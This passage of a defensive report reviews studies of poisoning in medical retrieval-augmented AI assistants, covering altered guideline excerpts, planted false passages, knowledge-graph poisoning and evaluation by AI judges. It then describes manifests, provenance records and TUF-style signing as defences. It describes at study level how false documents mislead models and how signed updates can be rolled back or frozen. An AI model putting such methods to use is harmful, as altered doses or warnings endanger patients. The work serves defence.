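In the main text, Omar and colleagues report unrounded failure rates that include 61.7% for removed warnings, 54.2% for changed doses and 11.9% for outdated-version marks. The counts behind the unrounded rates can't all be right, because they add up to 12,002 decisions and 5,616 failures, while the study's totals are 10,500 and 4,266. The extra 1,502 decisions would have to include 1,350 failures, a rate of 90%, but even the worst model failed only 56% of the time.

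The decision counts in the appendix fit the study's design. For example, 40 cases had a removed warning, so 21 models would make 840 decisions, which matches the appendix but not the 941 in the main text. The appendix counts for all ten kinds add up to 10,500. The appendix figures are therefore probably more accurate, and they weaken one of the preprint's main claims. In the main text, models chose the altered excerpt in 56% of decisions involving warnings, allergies, contraindications or doses, which is worse than chance, but the appendix figure is 48.8%, about what guessing would give.

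Removed warnings still look worse than chance, at 58%, but the order of the excerpts probably explains that too. In Gorenshtein and colleagues' results for each model, 11 of the 21 models got exactly 24 of the 40 cases wrong, including GPT-4o-mini, which nearly always chose the first excerpt, and DeepSeek Reasoner, the best model overall. The altered excerpt also came first in the same number of cases for every model, which suggests that the order was fixed for each case. If it came first in 24 of these 40 cases, a model that detected no difference and chose the first excerpt would get exactly 24 wrong. Removed or reversed contraindications show the same pattern, with 12 models getting exactly 31 of 70 wrong.

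The models did not prefer guidelines without warnings, but many of them apparently could not tell that a warning was missing. This is still a risk for hospitals, because deleting a line is easy and leaves nothing that looks odd. Some of the test pairs may also have been unfair. In one, the question was about brain imaging but the missing warning was about reversing anticoagulants, so a model could have answered well from either excerpt.

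Better models did help with other changes. DeepSeek Reasoner chose correctly in 94% of the cases with deleted allergy information, compared with 26% for Mixtral-8x7B, and in 78% of the cases with a changed dose, compared with 30% for Mixtral-8x7B.

The low rate for outdated-version marks offers limited reassurance, because in the published example the medical content stayed the same and the altered version was labeled as an archived edition from 2008. An attacker would instead label a false text as current. The invented citations should also have been easy to catch, because the examples had the word "fake" in their reference numbers, but models still chose those excerpts at least a third of the time.

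A second study used human ratings to look at how well different errors were hidden. Zhang, Zeng and Xin (2026), in *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge*, had a language model write false passages of four kinds for medical exam questions. One medically trained reviewer then rated 112 of the passages, 28 of each kind:

| Kind of false passage | Share in which the reviewer found the error hard to spot |
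|---|---|
| Contraindication reversed | 93% |
| Evidence pointing to a similar disease | 86% |
| Selective support for a wrong answer | 82% |
| Outdated guideline | 0% |

These ratings come from one person and measure how hard an error is for a careful human reader to notice, which may differ from how hard it is for a model. Even so, in both studies changes to contraindications were hard to notice and outdated material was easy to notice. Outdated passages can still do damage if nobody reviews them, and the same reviewer judged that 93% of them fully supported a wrong answer.

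Yang and colleagues wrote false radiology reports that changed details on which doctors might reasonably disagree, such as how serious a finding was or how soon the patient needed another scan. They avoided plain factual errors because, they reasoned, models tend to reject or correct them. This fits the ClashEval result that models adopt moderate changes to a dose more readily than extreme ones. For the belmacillin guideline, the most worrying edits are probably a deleted allergy line and a plausible change to the kidney dose.

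### How far false evidence lowers accuracy

Zhang, Zeng and Xin also measured how their false passages affected models' answers. Each passage supported one wrong option, and the researchers kept only those that at least two of three AI judges rated as subtly wrong. This left 2,400 questions with false evidence. When models received the passages without special precautions, their accuracy fell from 85.7% to 33.3%.

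DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the main model in the study, received a more cautious prompt, with a warning that the evidence might be irrelevant, outdated or unsafe and an instruction to use it only if it directly supported an answer. Accuracy still fell from 86.4% without documents to 54.7% with the false ones. It fell further on a harder set of questions, from 72.9% to 34.1%. Ignoring all documents would not be a good solution, because real abstracts raised the same model's accuracy from 48.1% to 69.7% on questions about published research.

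The design of this test resembles an in-place edit in one important respect: the model had the false passage and no genuine one to set against it. But these were exam questions that the model could usually answer by itself, unlike questions about a hospital's local doses. Three other features of the test affect how far the figures apply:

- The filter removed clumsy passages, so the results describe well-made poison. It was not perfect, and the reviewer found that 13 of 196 false texts actually supported the correct answer.
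- Zhang, Zeng and Xin ran the models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The reasoning models in the Mount Sinai test did better than the others, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro might resist more with it on.
- Most of the questions were multiple choice. When the researchers hid the options and made the model write its answer, retrieval still did badly, with 23.8% accuracy on its worst set of questions. Answering without documents never fell below 60.6%.

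(The paper's main subject is a router that decides, for each question, whether to trust the evidence. It is one of several automatic checks that a system could use.)

Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, found a smaller effect with GPT-5. They used health questions from TREC, a series of tests for search systems, and measured how often each model's answer matched the accepted one. On the 2020 questions, GPT-5's answers matched 86.3% of the time without documents, 94.8% with a helpful document and 80.2% with a harmful one. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku also scored 86.3% without documents, but harmful documents lowered their scores to 70.3% and 66.2%, respectively.

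GPT-5 looks more robust on these figures, but the evidence is weak. Its score without documents had an uncertainty range of 72.7% to 100%, so a six-point fall could be chance. The harmful documents also already existed in the test collection. When Amirshahi and colleagues tried documents made to mislead, the kind they named "Liar" produced the lowest agreement. The passages in the exam-question study were also made to mislead, and each targeted a single question, which probably explains much of why the loss there was more than fifty points rather than six.

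The wording of the question also mattered. On the 2021 questions, GPT-4.1 without documents agreed with the accepted answer 88.9% of the time when the user asked neutrally and 66.7% when the question leaned towards the wrong answer. With a helpful document, agreement on leading questions rose to 93.0%. A doctor who asks the assistant to confirm a misremembered dose therefore relies more on the document for a correction than one who asks an open question, and a document that someone has altered will not provide it.

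The tests on medical images are the only ones here that ran the whole sequence, from retrieval to answer. Averaged over five models and several tasks, the attack by Yang and colleagues reduced performance by 8.78%. That sounds mild, but the average includes all the questions for which the system never retrieved a planted report. The results for GPT-5 on multiple-choice questions about one large set of chest X-rays separate the two effects. On this scale, 0% is what guessing would score and 100% is perfect:

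| Condition | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | 74.7% |
| Retrieval from a clean collection | 81.2% |
| Retrieval from a poisoned collection, all questions | 70.3% or 72.3%, depending on the retriever |
| Only the questions for which the system retrieved a planted report | 44.4% |

When the system retrieved the planted report, GPT-5 did far worse than with no documents at all. The questions in the last row may have been harder than average, which would exaggerate the drop. The system also retrieved only one report per question, so no genuine report could contradict the false one. The effect was much smaller on yes-or-no questions about another set of X-rays, where GPT-5 scored 93.9% with a clean collection and 87.4% when the system had retrieved a planted report.

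### How much harm the answers could do

A simple accuracy score treats a wrong answer about a drug's history the same as a wrong answer about its dose, although the wrong dose is more dangerous. *MPIB* (Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark; Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) instead rates the severity of each answer. Despite its name, many of its poisoned documents contain false claims as well as, or instead of, instructions to the model. These claims exaggerate evidence, play down a contraindication or present old advice as new.

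An AI judge gave each answer a score from 0 (safe) to 4 (critical). A score of 2 means a moderate error that could mislead someone, and 3 means a serious one that could cause harm. The researchers then reported two rates:

- Moderate-or-worse harm is the share of answers that scored 2 or more.
- Severe harm is the share that scored 3 or more.

Across 13 models without added defences, poisoned documents led to moderate-or-worse harm in 53.1% to 92.2% of answers and to severe harm in 1.6% to 64.1%. Models with the same rate of moderate-or-worse harm can differ widely in severe harm. For Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the first rate was 59.4%, but the rate of severe harm was 1.6% for Qwen and 37.5% for Llama.

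Training on medical text did not reliably make a model safer. Two versions of Meditron, a medical model, gave severely harmful answers more than half the time, while the three general-purpose Qwen models did so in 1.6% to 12.5% of cases. The medical models were mostly small or old, so their medical training may not have caused the harmful answers.

The percentages are imprecise because the test set had only 64 questions with poisoned documents. Each answer counts for 1.6 percentage points, and the lowest rate of severe harm comes from a single answer. None of the 64 questions were in the benchmark's medication and dosing category, and nearly all the poisoned-document questions in the full benchmark concern research evidence and guidelines. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about the effects of an altered dose.

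The AI judge is a bigger problem. It was Qwen-2.5-72B, which was also one of the 13 models tested and had helped build the benchmark. Across all attacks and defences, about 27% of its verdicts were in a form the software could not read, and Lee and colleagues counted these as harmful as a precaution. When they left the unreadable verdicts out of the harm count, the rate of severe harm for MMed-Llama-3-8B, the model with the worst result, fell from 64.1% to 21.9%. The highest rate for any model was then 54.7%.

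Two other AI judges also disagreed with the first one in some cases, matching its verdict on whether an answer to a poisoned document was severely harmful 75.0% and 78.5% of the time. The choice of judge made a much larger difference for attacks typed directly into the user's question, which don't involve the document store. Among readable verdicts on those attacks, Qwen-2.5-72B found severe harm in at least half of the answers from every model, while Mixtral-8x7B found it in less than 2% of answers from the same models.

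Two physicians scored 300 answers and agreed 97.3% of the time about which were severely harmful. This is evidence that people can apply the scale consistently, but it does not show that the AI judge applies it as they would. The differences between models are probably more reliable than the percentages themselves, but they also depend partly on the judge. For severe harm from poisoned documents, one alternative judge ranked the models in much the same order as the original judge did (a correlation of 0.86), while another ranked them rather differently (0.46).

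The benchmark also assumes that the system has already retrieved the poisoned document. As a check, the researchers mixed each poisoned document with one harmless document and eight irrelevant ones, and three retrievers consistently ranked the poisoned document in the top three. Ranking that high among ten documents is much easier than among thousands of guidelines. The harm rates therefore apply only to the part of the formula that comes after retrieval. Lee and colleagues also tested several simple defences, with mixed results.

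In July 2026 they ran a smaller check with newer models. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no severely harmful answers to the 64 questions, but the judge rated 40.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 54.7% of Gemini's as moderately harmful. The judge also classed about 80% of each model's answers as refusals, so at least 14 of GPT-5.5's answers must have counted as both refusals and moderately harmful. Perhaps those answers declined to recommend a treatment but repeated a misleading claim, or perhaps the judge treated an unhelpful refusal as harmful. Few hospitals would accept an assistant that avoids severe harm by refusing four in five questions, unless it refuses only when a document is poisoned.

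### Comparing the figures

| Study | What it counted | Did the system have to retrieve the false text? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xian and colleagues | Planted documents among the top two results | Yes, and the test ended there | 58% to 100% |
| Omar and colleagues | Choices of an altered excerpt over the genuine one | No | 40.6% |
| Zhang, Zeng and Xin | Correct answers to exam questions | No | Fell from 85.7% to 33.3% |
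| Amirshahi and colleagues | Answers that agreed with the accepted one | No | GPT-5 fell from 86.3% to 80.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | Performance on medical images | Yes | Fell by 8.78% on average |
| Lee and colleagues | Answers that an AI judge rated harmful | No | Moderate or worse: 53% to 92%; severe: 1.6% to 64% |

Multiplying a retrieval rate from one row by an adoption rate from another would mean little, because the two rates were measured on different texts. The documents that Xian and colleagues planted matched questions well, but nobody measured whether they were persuasive, or whether a retriever would find the persuasive passages in the exam-question study. PoisonedRAG and its successors showed that a text can do well on one measure and badly on the other. The multiplication makes more sense for an in-place edit, since the altered passage inherits the retrieval rate of the genuine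 one, which a hospital can measure on its own system without poisoning anything.

The newest models in these studies are DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5, which the researchers used in June and July 2026, so the results do not cover the strongest models available at the end of that year. None of the six studies tested a local dose that appears nowhere outside the hospital. The closest evidence is the FutureBench test with recent news.

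## Recording sources and deciding which documents to admit

Before adding a guideline to the index, a hospital can find out who issued it, how it arrived and whether anyone has changed it since, which the model cannot do.

Researchers have given this stage little attention. Xu and colleagues found only four defences that act mainly on the document store, compared with 42 attacks. Two of the four only trace a wrong answer back to the passage that caused it. The other two are D-RAG, which decentralises source records and access control, and Proof-Carrying Answers, which uses cryptography to tie an answer to the sources of its evidence. The ratio is a rough guide, since experts chose nearly all of the survey's 135 works from 552 that met its criteria. Access control and lists of approved files are also ordinary office security, so few people would write research papers about them. Even so, hospitals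 will find very little tested advice on admitting documents.

### From inventory to index

The order of these steps matters, because a manifest made too early can give a poisoned document official status.

1. Make an inventory. List every document the assistant can retrieve, every folder or feed that supplies documents, and everything derived from them, including graph entries and cached answers. Find an owner for each document and take out drafts, duplicates and anything nobody will own. Don't simply hash whatever is in the store and call the result a manifest. If someone altered the kidney dose last month, that would certify the altered file.
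2. Remove write rights that people don't need. Of the forty people who can edit a guideline folder, perhaps four write guidelines, and the others can manage with read access. Include the accounts that are easy to forget, such as those of suppliers' support staff, automatic upload programs and database administrators.
3. Separate those who edit from those who publish. A pharmacist who drafts edition 5 should not be able to release it, and the software should enforce this by refusing to let one account do both. A thief with one stolen password then can't complete the change.
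4. Fetch guidelines from the issuer. For national guidance, use the issuer's own site or feed rather than an email attachment or a colleague's copy. For a local guideline, collect the final file from the committee that wrote it. Keep the original file untouched and extract text from a copy.
5. Record provenance on arrival. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording who added each document, when and under what authority. Anyone who tries to reconstruct this a year later will be guessing from file dates.
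6. Add the hash to the manifest once the document has clinical approval. Only publishers should be able to write to the manifest. The program that builds the index needs to read it but never to change it.
7. Index only what the manifest lists. The program computes each file's hash, looks it up, and refuses the file if there is no match. It should also tell a person about each refusal, because an unexpected file is either somebody's mistake or an attempted attack.

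IHE's *Computable Care Guidelines*, a trial standard for guidelines that software can execute, makes a similar separation between the roles of publishing a guideline, storing it and applying it to a patient. These are roles for software, and a single product may fill several of them, so the hospital still has to separate its staff's accounts. IHE considers guidelines a target for attackers because anyone who can alter the recommendations may affect the care of entire populations.

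Suppose the insider at Eastmere changes "every 24 hours" to "every 8 hours" in the PDF. The hash no longer matches, so the next index build rejects the file, and the insider has to persuade a publisher to list the altered version. An attacker who writes directly to the stored passages after the build avoids all seven steps. Signing the index helps against this attack, as do periodic audits, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends. An auditor can extract the text from the listed PDFs again and compare it with the stored passages.

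### What the provenance record should contain

This is an invented record for Eastmere's invented guideline:

| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and title | EM-014, "Urinary infection in adults" | Links all editions of the guideline |
| Edition | 4 | Distinguishes the current text from older ones |
| Replaces | Edition 3, with its hash | Identifies the file to remove from the index |
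| Issuer | Eastmere Antimicrobial Committee | An auditor can ask the committee for its own copy |
| Valid from | 2 March 2026 | Keeps a future rule out of today's answers |
| Expires | 1 March 2028 | Prompts the committee to renew or withdraw the guideline |
| Obtained from | The committee's document register, 25 February 2026 | An auditor can repeat the download and compare |
| Added by | A named pharmacist | Gives investigators someone to ask |
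| Approved by | A named doctor and a second pharmacist, 26 February 2026 | The software can check that nobody approved their own upload |
| Hash | SHA-256 value of the PDF | Reveals any later change to the file |
| Status | Current | Lets staff suspend a guideline without deleting it |
| Index build | 212 | Helps staff find the passages, graph entries and cached answers made from the file |

The "replaces" field is the most dangerous one. It lets the software remove edition 3 of a guideline as soon as edition 4 arrives, which prevents the assistant from using outdated guidance. But an attacker who can fill in the field can upload a false edition 5 and have the software delete the genuine edition 4. The software should therefore ignore the field until someone other than the uploader has approved the record.

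Expiry dates are also awkward to handle. If the assistant drops a guideline on its expiry date, doctors may lose correct advice because a committee postponed a meeting. If nothing happens on that date, recording it serves no purpose. A reasonable compromise is to warn the guideline's owner a few months ahead, show doctors a notice after the date, and automatically remove only editions that the hospital has replaced.

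Hospitals can record all this in an existing format. HL7's *Resource Provenance* is part of FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health data. Each Provenance entry describes one activity, such as creating, revising or signing something. It must identify the item that resulted and at least one responsible person, organisation or device. It can also give the time, the policy that applied, the body on whose behalf someone acted, a digital signature, and the earlier material used, with a role such as "source", "revision" or "removal". Eastmere's record could name the pharmacist as acting for the committee and list edition 3 under "revision". An example entry from HL7 points specifically to version 4 of a document. A hospital should also specify the version, since an entry that covered every version would cover an altered one too.

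The format has no field for edition or expiry. HL7 advises developers to use a document's own fields where those exist, so these would have to go in the description of the guideline itself. The ballot draft of the next release adds a free-text field for the reason behind a change and more guidance on replacement and removal. IHE narrows the format for signed guidelines and requires the publishing organisation and the time. It does not require any person's name, so a hospital that wants to know who approved a dose would have to add it.

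Most fields in a FHIR Provenance entry are optional, so software can follow the standard and record very little. The program that makes a change normally also writes the Provenance entry about it, so an attacker who controls that program can write a false entry. FHIR has a separate log format, AuditEvent, and the system that receives the change often creates that log. Keeping both records and comparing them forces an attacker to falsify records in two places.

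### Excluding documents that nobody has listed

The strictest way to use these records is to keep every unlisted document away from the model. The closest measured test of this comes from building regulations. In a master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, Yingyan He (2026) built an assistant on official British guidance and asked it 150 questions, mostly about values such as the width of an escape stair. These values are fairly similar to drug doses, since each comes from an official document that the government amends from time to time. But this is one student's work on one system with one model, and the same person wrote the questions and analysed the results.

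The assistant ran on LightRAG, open-source software that retrieves passages and builds a knowledge graph from the documents. The researcher planted five false passages for each question. The attack succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions, meaning that in at least two of three runs the answer contained the false value and none of the correct ones. Answers that gave both values did not count as successes, so this figure understates the damage. About six in ten poisoned answers omitted the correct value, whether or not they gave the false one.

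A second attack, aimed at the graph, succeeded on 22 of the 150 questions. The thesis tests its defences only against this weaker attack, with 72 poisoned questions and 78 unpoisoned ones:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Refusal rate, poisoned questions | Correct, poisoned questions | Correct, unpoisoned questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Manifest filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
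| Graph check | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
| Answer check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Manifest filter and answer check | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |

The manifest filter favoured passages from files whose names and hashes were in the manifest, so strongly that unlisted passages never reached the model. With the filter, the model answered twice the share of poisoned questions correctly and refused none of them. The graph check, which compared numbers in the graph with a table of approved values, made no measurable difference.

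The answer check compared each sentence of an answer with the cited documents and withheld the answer if it could not confirm every sentence. The four combinations that included it had low attack success rates, but they refused 69% to 80% of poisoned questions and gave far fewer correct answers to ordinary ones. In the main run, the check never identified a contradiction and withheld answers only because it could not confirm them. LightRAG cites whole files rather than passages, so the check had to compare each sentence with a lot of unrelated text, and a better-built version might do much better. A buyer should ask for the refusal rate whenever a supplier advertises a low attack success rate.

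He also tried poisoned passages tailored to each defence, and none reached the model with all three defences on either. The filter does not assess wording, so writing more persuasively does not help an attacker. However, the attacker in these tests could not edit existing documents or change the manifest. An insider might be able to do both, so the manifest needs stricter write permissions than the folder.

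The filter caused no measurable loss of accuracy on an index with no poisoned documents. This result offers limited reassurance, because every document in that index was on the manifest and the filter had nothing to remove. A variant that used a different graph search in part of its scoring lost 32 percentage points of accuracy on the same index.

Even with the filter on, five of 216 answers to poisoned questions gave the false value, although none cited a planted passage. For two such questions from a later run, He captured everything the model received and found the false claim in the graph's descriptions of entities and relationships. LightRAG writes those descriptions when it indexes the documents, merging text from several of them without recording which document each statement came from. The filter ran when someone asked a question, after LightRAG had already copied the false claim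 into the graph.

A hospital should therefore check the manifest before indexing, as in step 7. This check matters most for products that build knowledge graphs or use a model to write descriptions of the documents, as SmartGuideline and the Seattle assistant do. A supplier may truthfully say that its product retrieves only approved passages even though unapproved text still reaches the model another way.

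### Ranking trusted documents higher

A less strict alternative to excluding untrusted documents is to keep every document but rank trusted ones higher. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested this rule on the memory of AI agents, meaning the notes that software saves from earlier conversations and retrieves later. The software was Aegis, which Karunanidhi's own company makes.

The test used 120 questions and added three false memories for each, about 1.2% of the stored material. The false memories were ordinary statements, such as the wrong number of playlists in someone's music account. Accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. A screening program that had caught 83% of indirect prompt injections rejected none of the 360 false memories, which contained no instructions to detect.

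Aegis also ranks memories by a score that combines similarity with trust. Leaving out some smaller terms, it is

score = a × similarity + b × trust

where trust is 0 for an untrusted source and 0.7 for an internal one. An untrusted memory comes out ahead if its lead in similarity is greater than 0.7 × b / a. With the product's original weights, a = 0.60 and b = 0.15, the lead has to exceed 0.175. The false memories, which reused the wording of the questions, had a lead of 0.32. Accuracy with this ranking was 31.7%, no better than chance variation would explain.

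Karunanidhi then raised b to 0.35 and lowered a to 0.45, so that the lead had to exceed 0.54. Results depended on what the untrusted material contained:

| Stored material | Accuracy without trust ranking | Accuracy with the higher trust weight |
|---|---|---|
| False memories were the only untrusted material | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| False memories, plus many harmless untrusted ones | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| No false memories, but the correct evidence was untrusted | 85.8% | 4.2% |

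The 70% is inflated, because the ranking also removed irrelevant material that would have distracted the model. In the last row, the correct evidence did not reach the model for any of the 120 questions. This was almost inevitable, because an untrusted passage would need a similarity above 1.14 to outrank a trusted one at 0.60, and cosine similarity can't exceed 1. At that weight, the ranking in effect excludes untrusted passages. The manifest filter in the building-regulations thesis was technically a ranking score too, and it worked because the gap between listed and unlisted passages was so large.

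Karunanidhi concludes that no weight in a score of this kind will both resist an attacker and keep useful untrusted material, at least with similarities like those in the test. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much of the prompt untrusted material may fill, but has not built or tested such a limit. It might suit a search of medical literature, but it seems a poor choice for looking up doses, since the CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG attacks usually needed only one document.

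Ranking documents by trust also depends on labelling their sources correctly. If someone edits a genuine guideline in place, the altered version keeps the original's trust level unless the system checks its hash. Karunanidhi cites an argument that attackers can hide the origin of untrusted text, for example by getting an agent to summarise it and store the summary as its own. A hospital pharmacist could similarly obscure a source by pasting a paragraph from a website into an official template, so the provenance record for that guideline should list the website as a source.

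### Showing the source to the model and the doctor

A hospital can also attach the source to each passage without changing the ranking, so that the model receives the issuer, edition and dates along with the dose. The evidence for this defence is mixed. Yingyan He cites an experiment by Liang and colleagues in which credibility labels cut the success rate of a graph attack from 89.2% to 45.7%. That is a large effect for a simple measure, but nearly half of the attacks still worked.

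Labels could also reduce confusion between editions. The thesis includes a small test of how the assistant handled different editions without an attacker. On two larger collections that contained amendments, it presented a rule that was not yet in force as current in one of five questions. In every collection, it failed both questions that asked which official document a value belonged to. Some of these errors probably occurred because the passages carried no edition details. São Paulo keeps version details in a separate passage, which could cause similar confusion. Copying the edition and dates into every passage would be an easy improvement.

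Doctors also need a label showing whether a source is on the approved list. In one test, invented amendment notices for three building rules led all 18 answers to present the false value as the current rule. Many of these answers also quoted the old, correct value, so the automatic scoring marked them as correct, even though a builder would have followed the false one. A visible warning that the 2026 amendment was not on the approved list would at least have given the reader a reason to check.

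Labels don't protect against edits to an existing document unless the software also checks the document's hash. For local doses, excluding unlisted documents and then labeling the rest is sensible.

### A genuine amendment that is not yet on the list

Excluding documents can delay urgent safety updates. Suppose that on a Friday evening the national regulator announces that belmacillin builds up dangerously in patients with poor kidney function, and that the dose below 30 mL per minute should be 200 mg every 24 hours instead of 400 mg. Both the notice and the drug are invented. Eastmere's committee doesn't meet until Tuesday, so until then the assistant will keep recommending twice the safe dose, with a citation. At the earlier invented rate of 40 relevant questions a week, it would receive about 23 in those four days.

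The building-regulations thesis appears to suggest that this drawback is small, but its filter leaked. The thesis tested a genuine 2026 amendment with 20 questions that depended on it. The assistant answered 3 correctly without the amendment, 16 with it on the manifest, and 17 with it indexed but unlisted. The filter should have kept the unlisted amendment out, but the wording reached the model through the graph, just as the poison did. A working filter would presumably have lowered the score to about 3. A hospital that fixes the leak should therefore expect to lose urgent unlisted amendments too, and needs a plan for them.

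Admitting a notice immediately because it is marked urgent would be a mistake, since an attacker would also mark a false notice urgent, and models readily accept that a new document has replaced an old one. Admitting it with a low trust score doesn't help either, because a false notice still gets through if trust counts for little in the ranking, and a genuine one is ranked too low to be retrieved if trust counts for a lot.

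It is safer to treat withdrawing an answer and adding one as separate decisions. Withdrawing the kidney dose requires little proof, because a false alarm only means that some doctors have to phone the pharmacy. Eastmere could let any on-call pharmacist change the guideline's status to "suspended". The assistant would then answer questions about belmacillin by saying that the dose is under review and giving the pharmacy's number. It should also stop using cached answers.

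Adding the new dose requires more proof, though it needn't wait until Tuesday:

- The on-call pharmacist finds the notice on the regulator's own site, without using the link in the email that reported it, and confirms it by phoning a number already on file.
- A second authorised person approves a temporary manifest entry for the notice. The provenance record names both people and gives the entry an expiry date of, say, Wednesday.
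- The software indexes the notice with a visible "temporary" label. The old kidney line stays suspended, so that the model does not receive both doses.
- On Tuesday the committee either issues edition 5 or rejects the change, and the publisher removes the temporary entry along with everything derived from it.

This could take an hour or two if the hospital has rehearsed it and has two authorised people on call. Smaller hospitals may not meet those conditions and may have to leave the suspension in place all weekend. They could instead let the regulator's feed add entries to the manifest automatically, but then anyone who broke into the feed could change doses without anyone at the hospital checking.

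Attackers can also abuse suspensions. Someone using a pharmacist's stolen account could suspend dozens of guidelines and leave doctors without the assistant. Eastmere could reduce the damage by limiting each account to a few suspensions a day and alerting the chief pharmacist to every one. A suspension should stay in place until the chief pharmacist decides to lift it, because if it lapsed automatically, the assistant would go back to recommending the old dose while the warning might still be true.

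## Signing documents and the index

An unsigned manifest protects Eastmere only while attackers can't write to it. Signing fixes this, because the assistant then accepts only manifests with signatures that require the publishers' private keys.

Software companies have a similar problem, since an attacker who tampers with an update can reach every computer that installs it. The Update Framework (TUF) is a public specification for secure updates that dates from 2009. Its rules also suit guidelines because they work the same way whatever a file contains.

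### Who holds which key

TUF divides the signing among four roles so that a thief with one stolen key gains as little as possible. The key holders in this table are invented:

| Role | What it signs | Key holders at Eastmere | Signatures needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that count for each role | Chief pharmacist, medical director, head of IT security | 2 of 3 |
| Targets | The manifest, with the hash and size of every file | Four publishers | 2 of 4 |
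| Snapshot | The current version number of every manifest | Release manager and a deputy | 1 of 2 |
| Timestamp | The hash of the latest snapshot | A server that signs automatically every hour | 1 |

The timestamp key has to be on a connected server, which makes it the easiest to steal, but someone who steals it still can't add a guideline. TUF recommends keeping the other keys offline, for example on a separate machine or in special hardware.

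The snapshot role prevents an attacker from combining manifests from different times. Suppose the hospital moves the penicillin warning from the infection guideline to a general allergy policy, and the two documents have separate manifests. An attacker could deliver the new infection manifest with the old allergy manifest. Both signatures would be valid, but neither document would contain the warning. A signed snapshot lets the software detect that the two manifests were never current at the same time.

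The targets role can also delegate part of its authority. Eastmere could let the antimicrobial committee sign for only the infection guidelines, so someone who stole the committee's keys could not change the anaesthesia guidelines.

### Releasing the belmacillin guideline

For edition 4, the process could go like this:

1. The committee approves the PDF. On a machine that editors cannot reach, a program extracts the passages, computes the embeddings and builds any graph entries. It hashes all of these as well as the PDF. If the manifest covered only the PDF, an attacker could change the stored kidney dose without breaking a signature.
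2. Two publishers compare the PDF and the extracted passages with the text the committee approved, then sign the manifest. The software counts each key only once, so one publisher cannot sign twice.
3. The release manager signs a new snapshot, and the timestamp server includes it in its next hourly signature.
4. Before using the release, the assistant's server checks the root list, the timestamp, the snapshot, the manifest and finally the hash of each file. Someone has to install the first root list by hand, because TUF cannot establish that initial trust itself.
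5. The server repeats the hash checks every night and at every restart, since somebody could alter a file after it has passed.

If a check fails during an update, TUF's rule is to discard the file, stop the update and report the failure. TUF leaves further decisions to whoever runs the system, so Eastmere needs its own rules:

- If a new release fails, keep using the previous one and phone the publishers. The cause may be an attack or someone using the wrong key.
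- If a file already in use fails the nightly check, suspend that guideline at once, because doctors may be receiving altered text.
- If the timestamp expires, keep answering, with a notice that the guidelines may be out of date, and call IT. Someone may be blocking updates, or the timestamp server may have crashed.

An attacker who controls the connection can always block updates. TUF can't prevent this, but it ensures that the hospital's software detects it.

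### Old editions and lost keys

Edition 3 of the belmacillin guideline once had valid signatures too, so an attacker might try to reinstate it and its old dose, which is called a rollback attack. To prevent this, the server stores the highest version number it has accepted and rejects anything lower. If the committee decides that edition 3 was right after all, the publishers have to release the old text as edition 5.

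The protection depends on the version numbers stored on the server. Restoring the server from last month's backup may also restore last month's version numbers, and the server would then accept outdated releases it should refuse. After any restore, staff should check the version numbers against a record kept elsewhere.

Expiry dates on signed files protect against a freeze attack, in which someone keeps delivering the same old files so that the server never receives a newer edition. TUF's *Roles and metadata* recommends a short expiry for the timestamp so that clients detect the attack quickly. If Eastmere's timestamps expire after a day, an attacker can hide a new edition for about a day before the expired timestamp triggers an alarm. A signed file's expiry date is separate from the guideline's own, which may be two years away.

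If a publisher loses the device that holds their key, two root holders sign a new root list without that key. The new list is valid only if it has enough signatures under both the old list and the new one, so a thief can't simply issue their own. If the current manifest relied on the lost key, it now has one valid signature instead of two, and another publisher must check and sign it. Eastmere should also review everything signed with the lost key since the publisher last definitely had the device.

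### Nine attacks on a signed update

In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) tested similar protections on a document store. They ran a RAG system offline on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer. Updates arrived as signed packages, each containing passages, their embeddings and a manifest. The first package had 950 passages from 28 Wikipedia articles.

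They compared two ways of checking an update. The basic method required a signature from any key on the device's list and matching hashes. The layered method also checked the version number, the expiry date, whether the key had been revoked, and whether the package suited the installed embedding model. The layered checks refused all nine attacks, while the basic ones let six through:

| Update offered to the device | Basic checks | Why the layered checks refused it |
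|---|---|---|
| An older package | Accepted | Version number not higher than the installed one |
| The current package issued again | Accepted | Version number not higher than the installed one |
| An expired package | Accepted | Past its expiry date |
| A package for another embedding model | Accepted | Wrong model |
| A package signed with a revoked key | Accepted | Revoked key |
| A package signed with a revoked key but naming the current one | Accepted | Signature does not fit the named key |
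| A package signed with an unknown key | Refused | Key not on the list |
| A package with one passage changed | Refused | Hash mismatch |
| A package with an index from a different build | Refused | Hash mismatch |

Six of the nine attacks succeeded against the basic method, but this is not an estimate of how often real attacks would succeed, because the method was deliberately simple and the researchers chose the attacks. All six used packages with a valid signature from a key on the device's list, so a supplier who promises only that "all content is digitally signed" may have no protection against any of them.

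The sixth attack in the table also got past the researchers' first version of the layered checks. That version accepted a signature from any listed key, then checked whether the key named in the manifest had been revoked, so an attacker could sign with a revoked key and name a good one. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found the flaw during review, fixed it and repeated the tests. A hospital should ask its supplier to demonstrate that its program rejects this attack, because the flaw doesn't show in normal use.

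The extra checks added little time. Both methods took about 4.5 milliseconds on the Raspberry Pi, while computing embeddings for the 950 passages took almost 29 minutes. However, the tests assumed that an attacker could not reset the stored version number and that the device activated the same files it had checked. The expiry check also relied on the device's clock, so an attacker who set it back could make an expired package look current.

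### When the signed text is false

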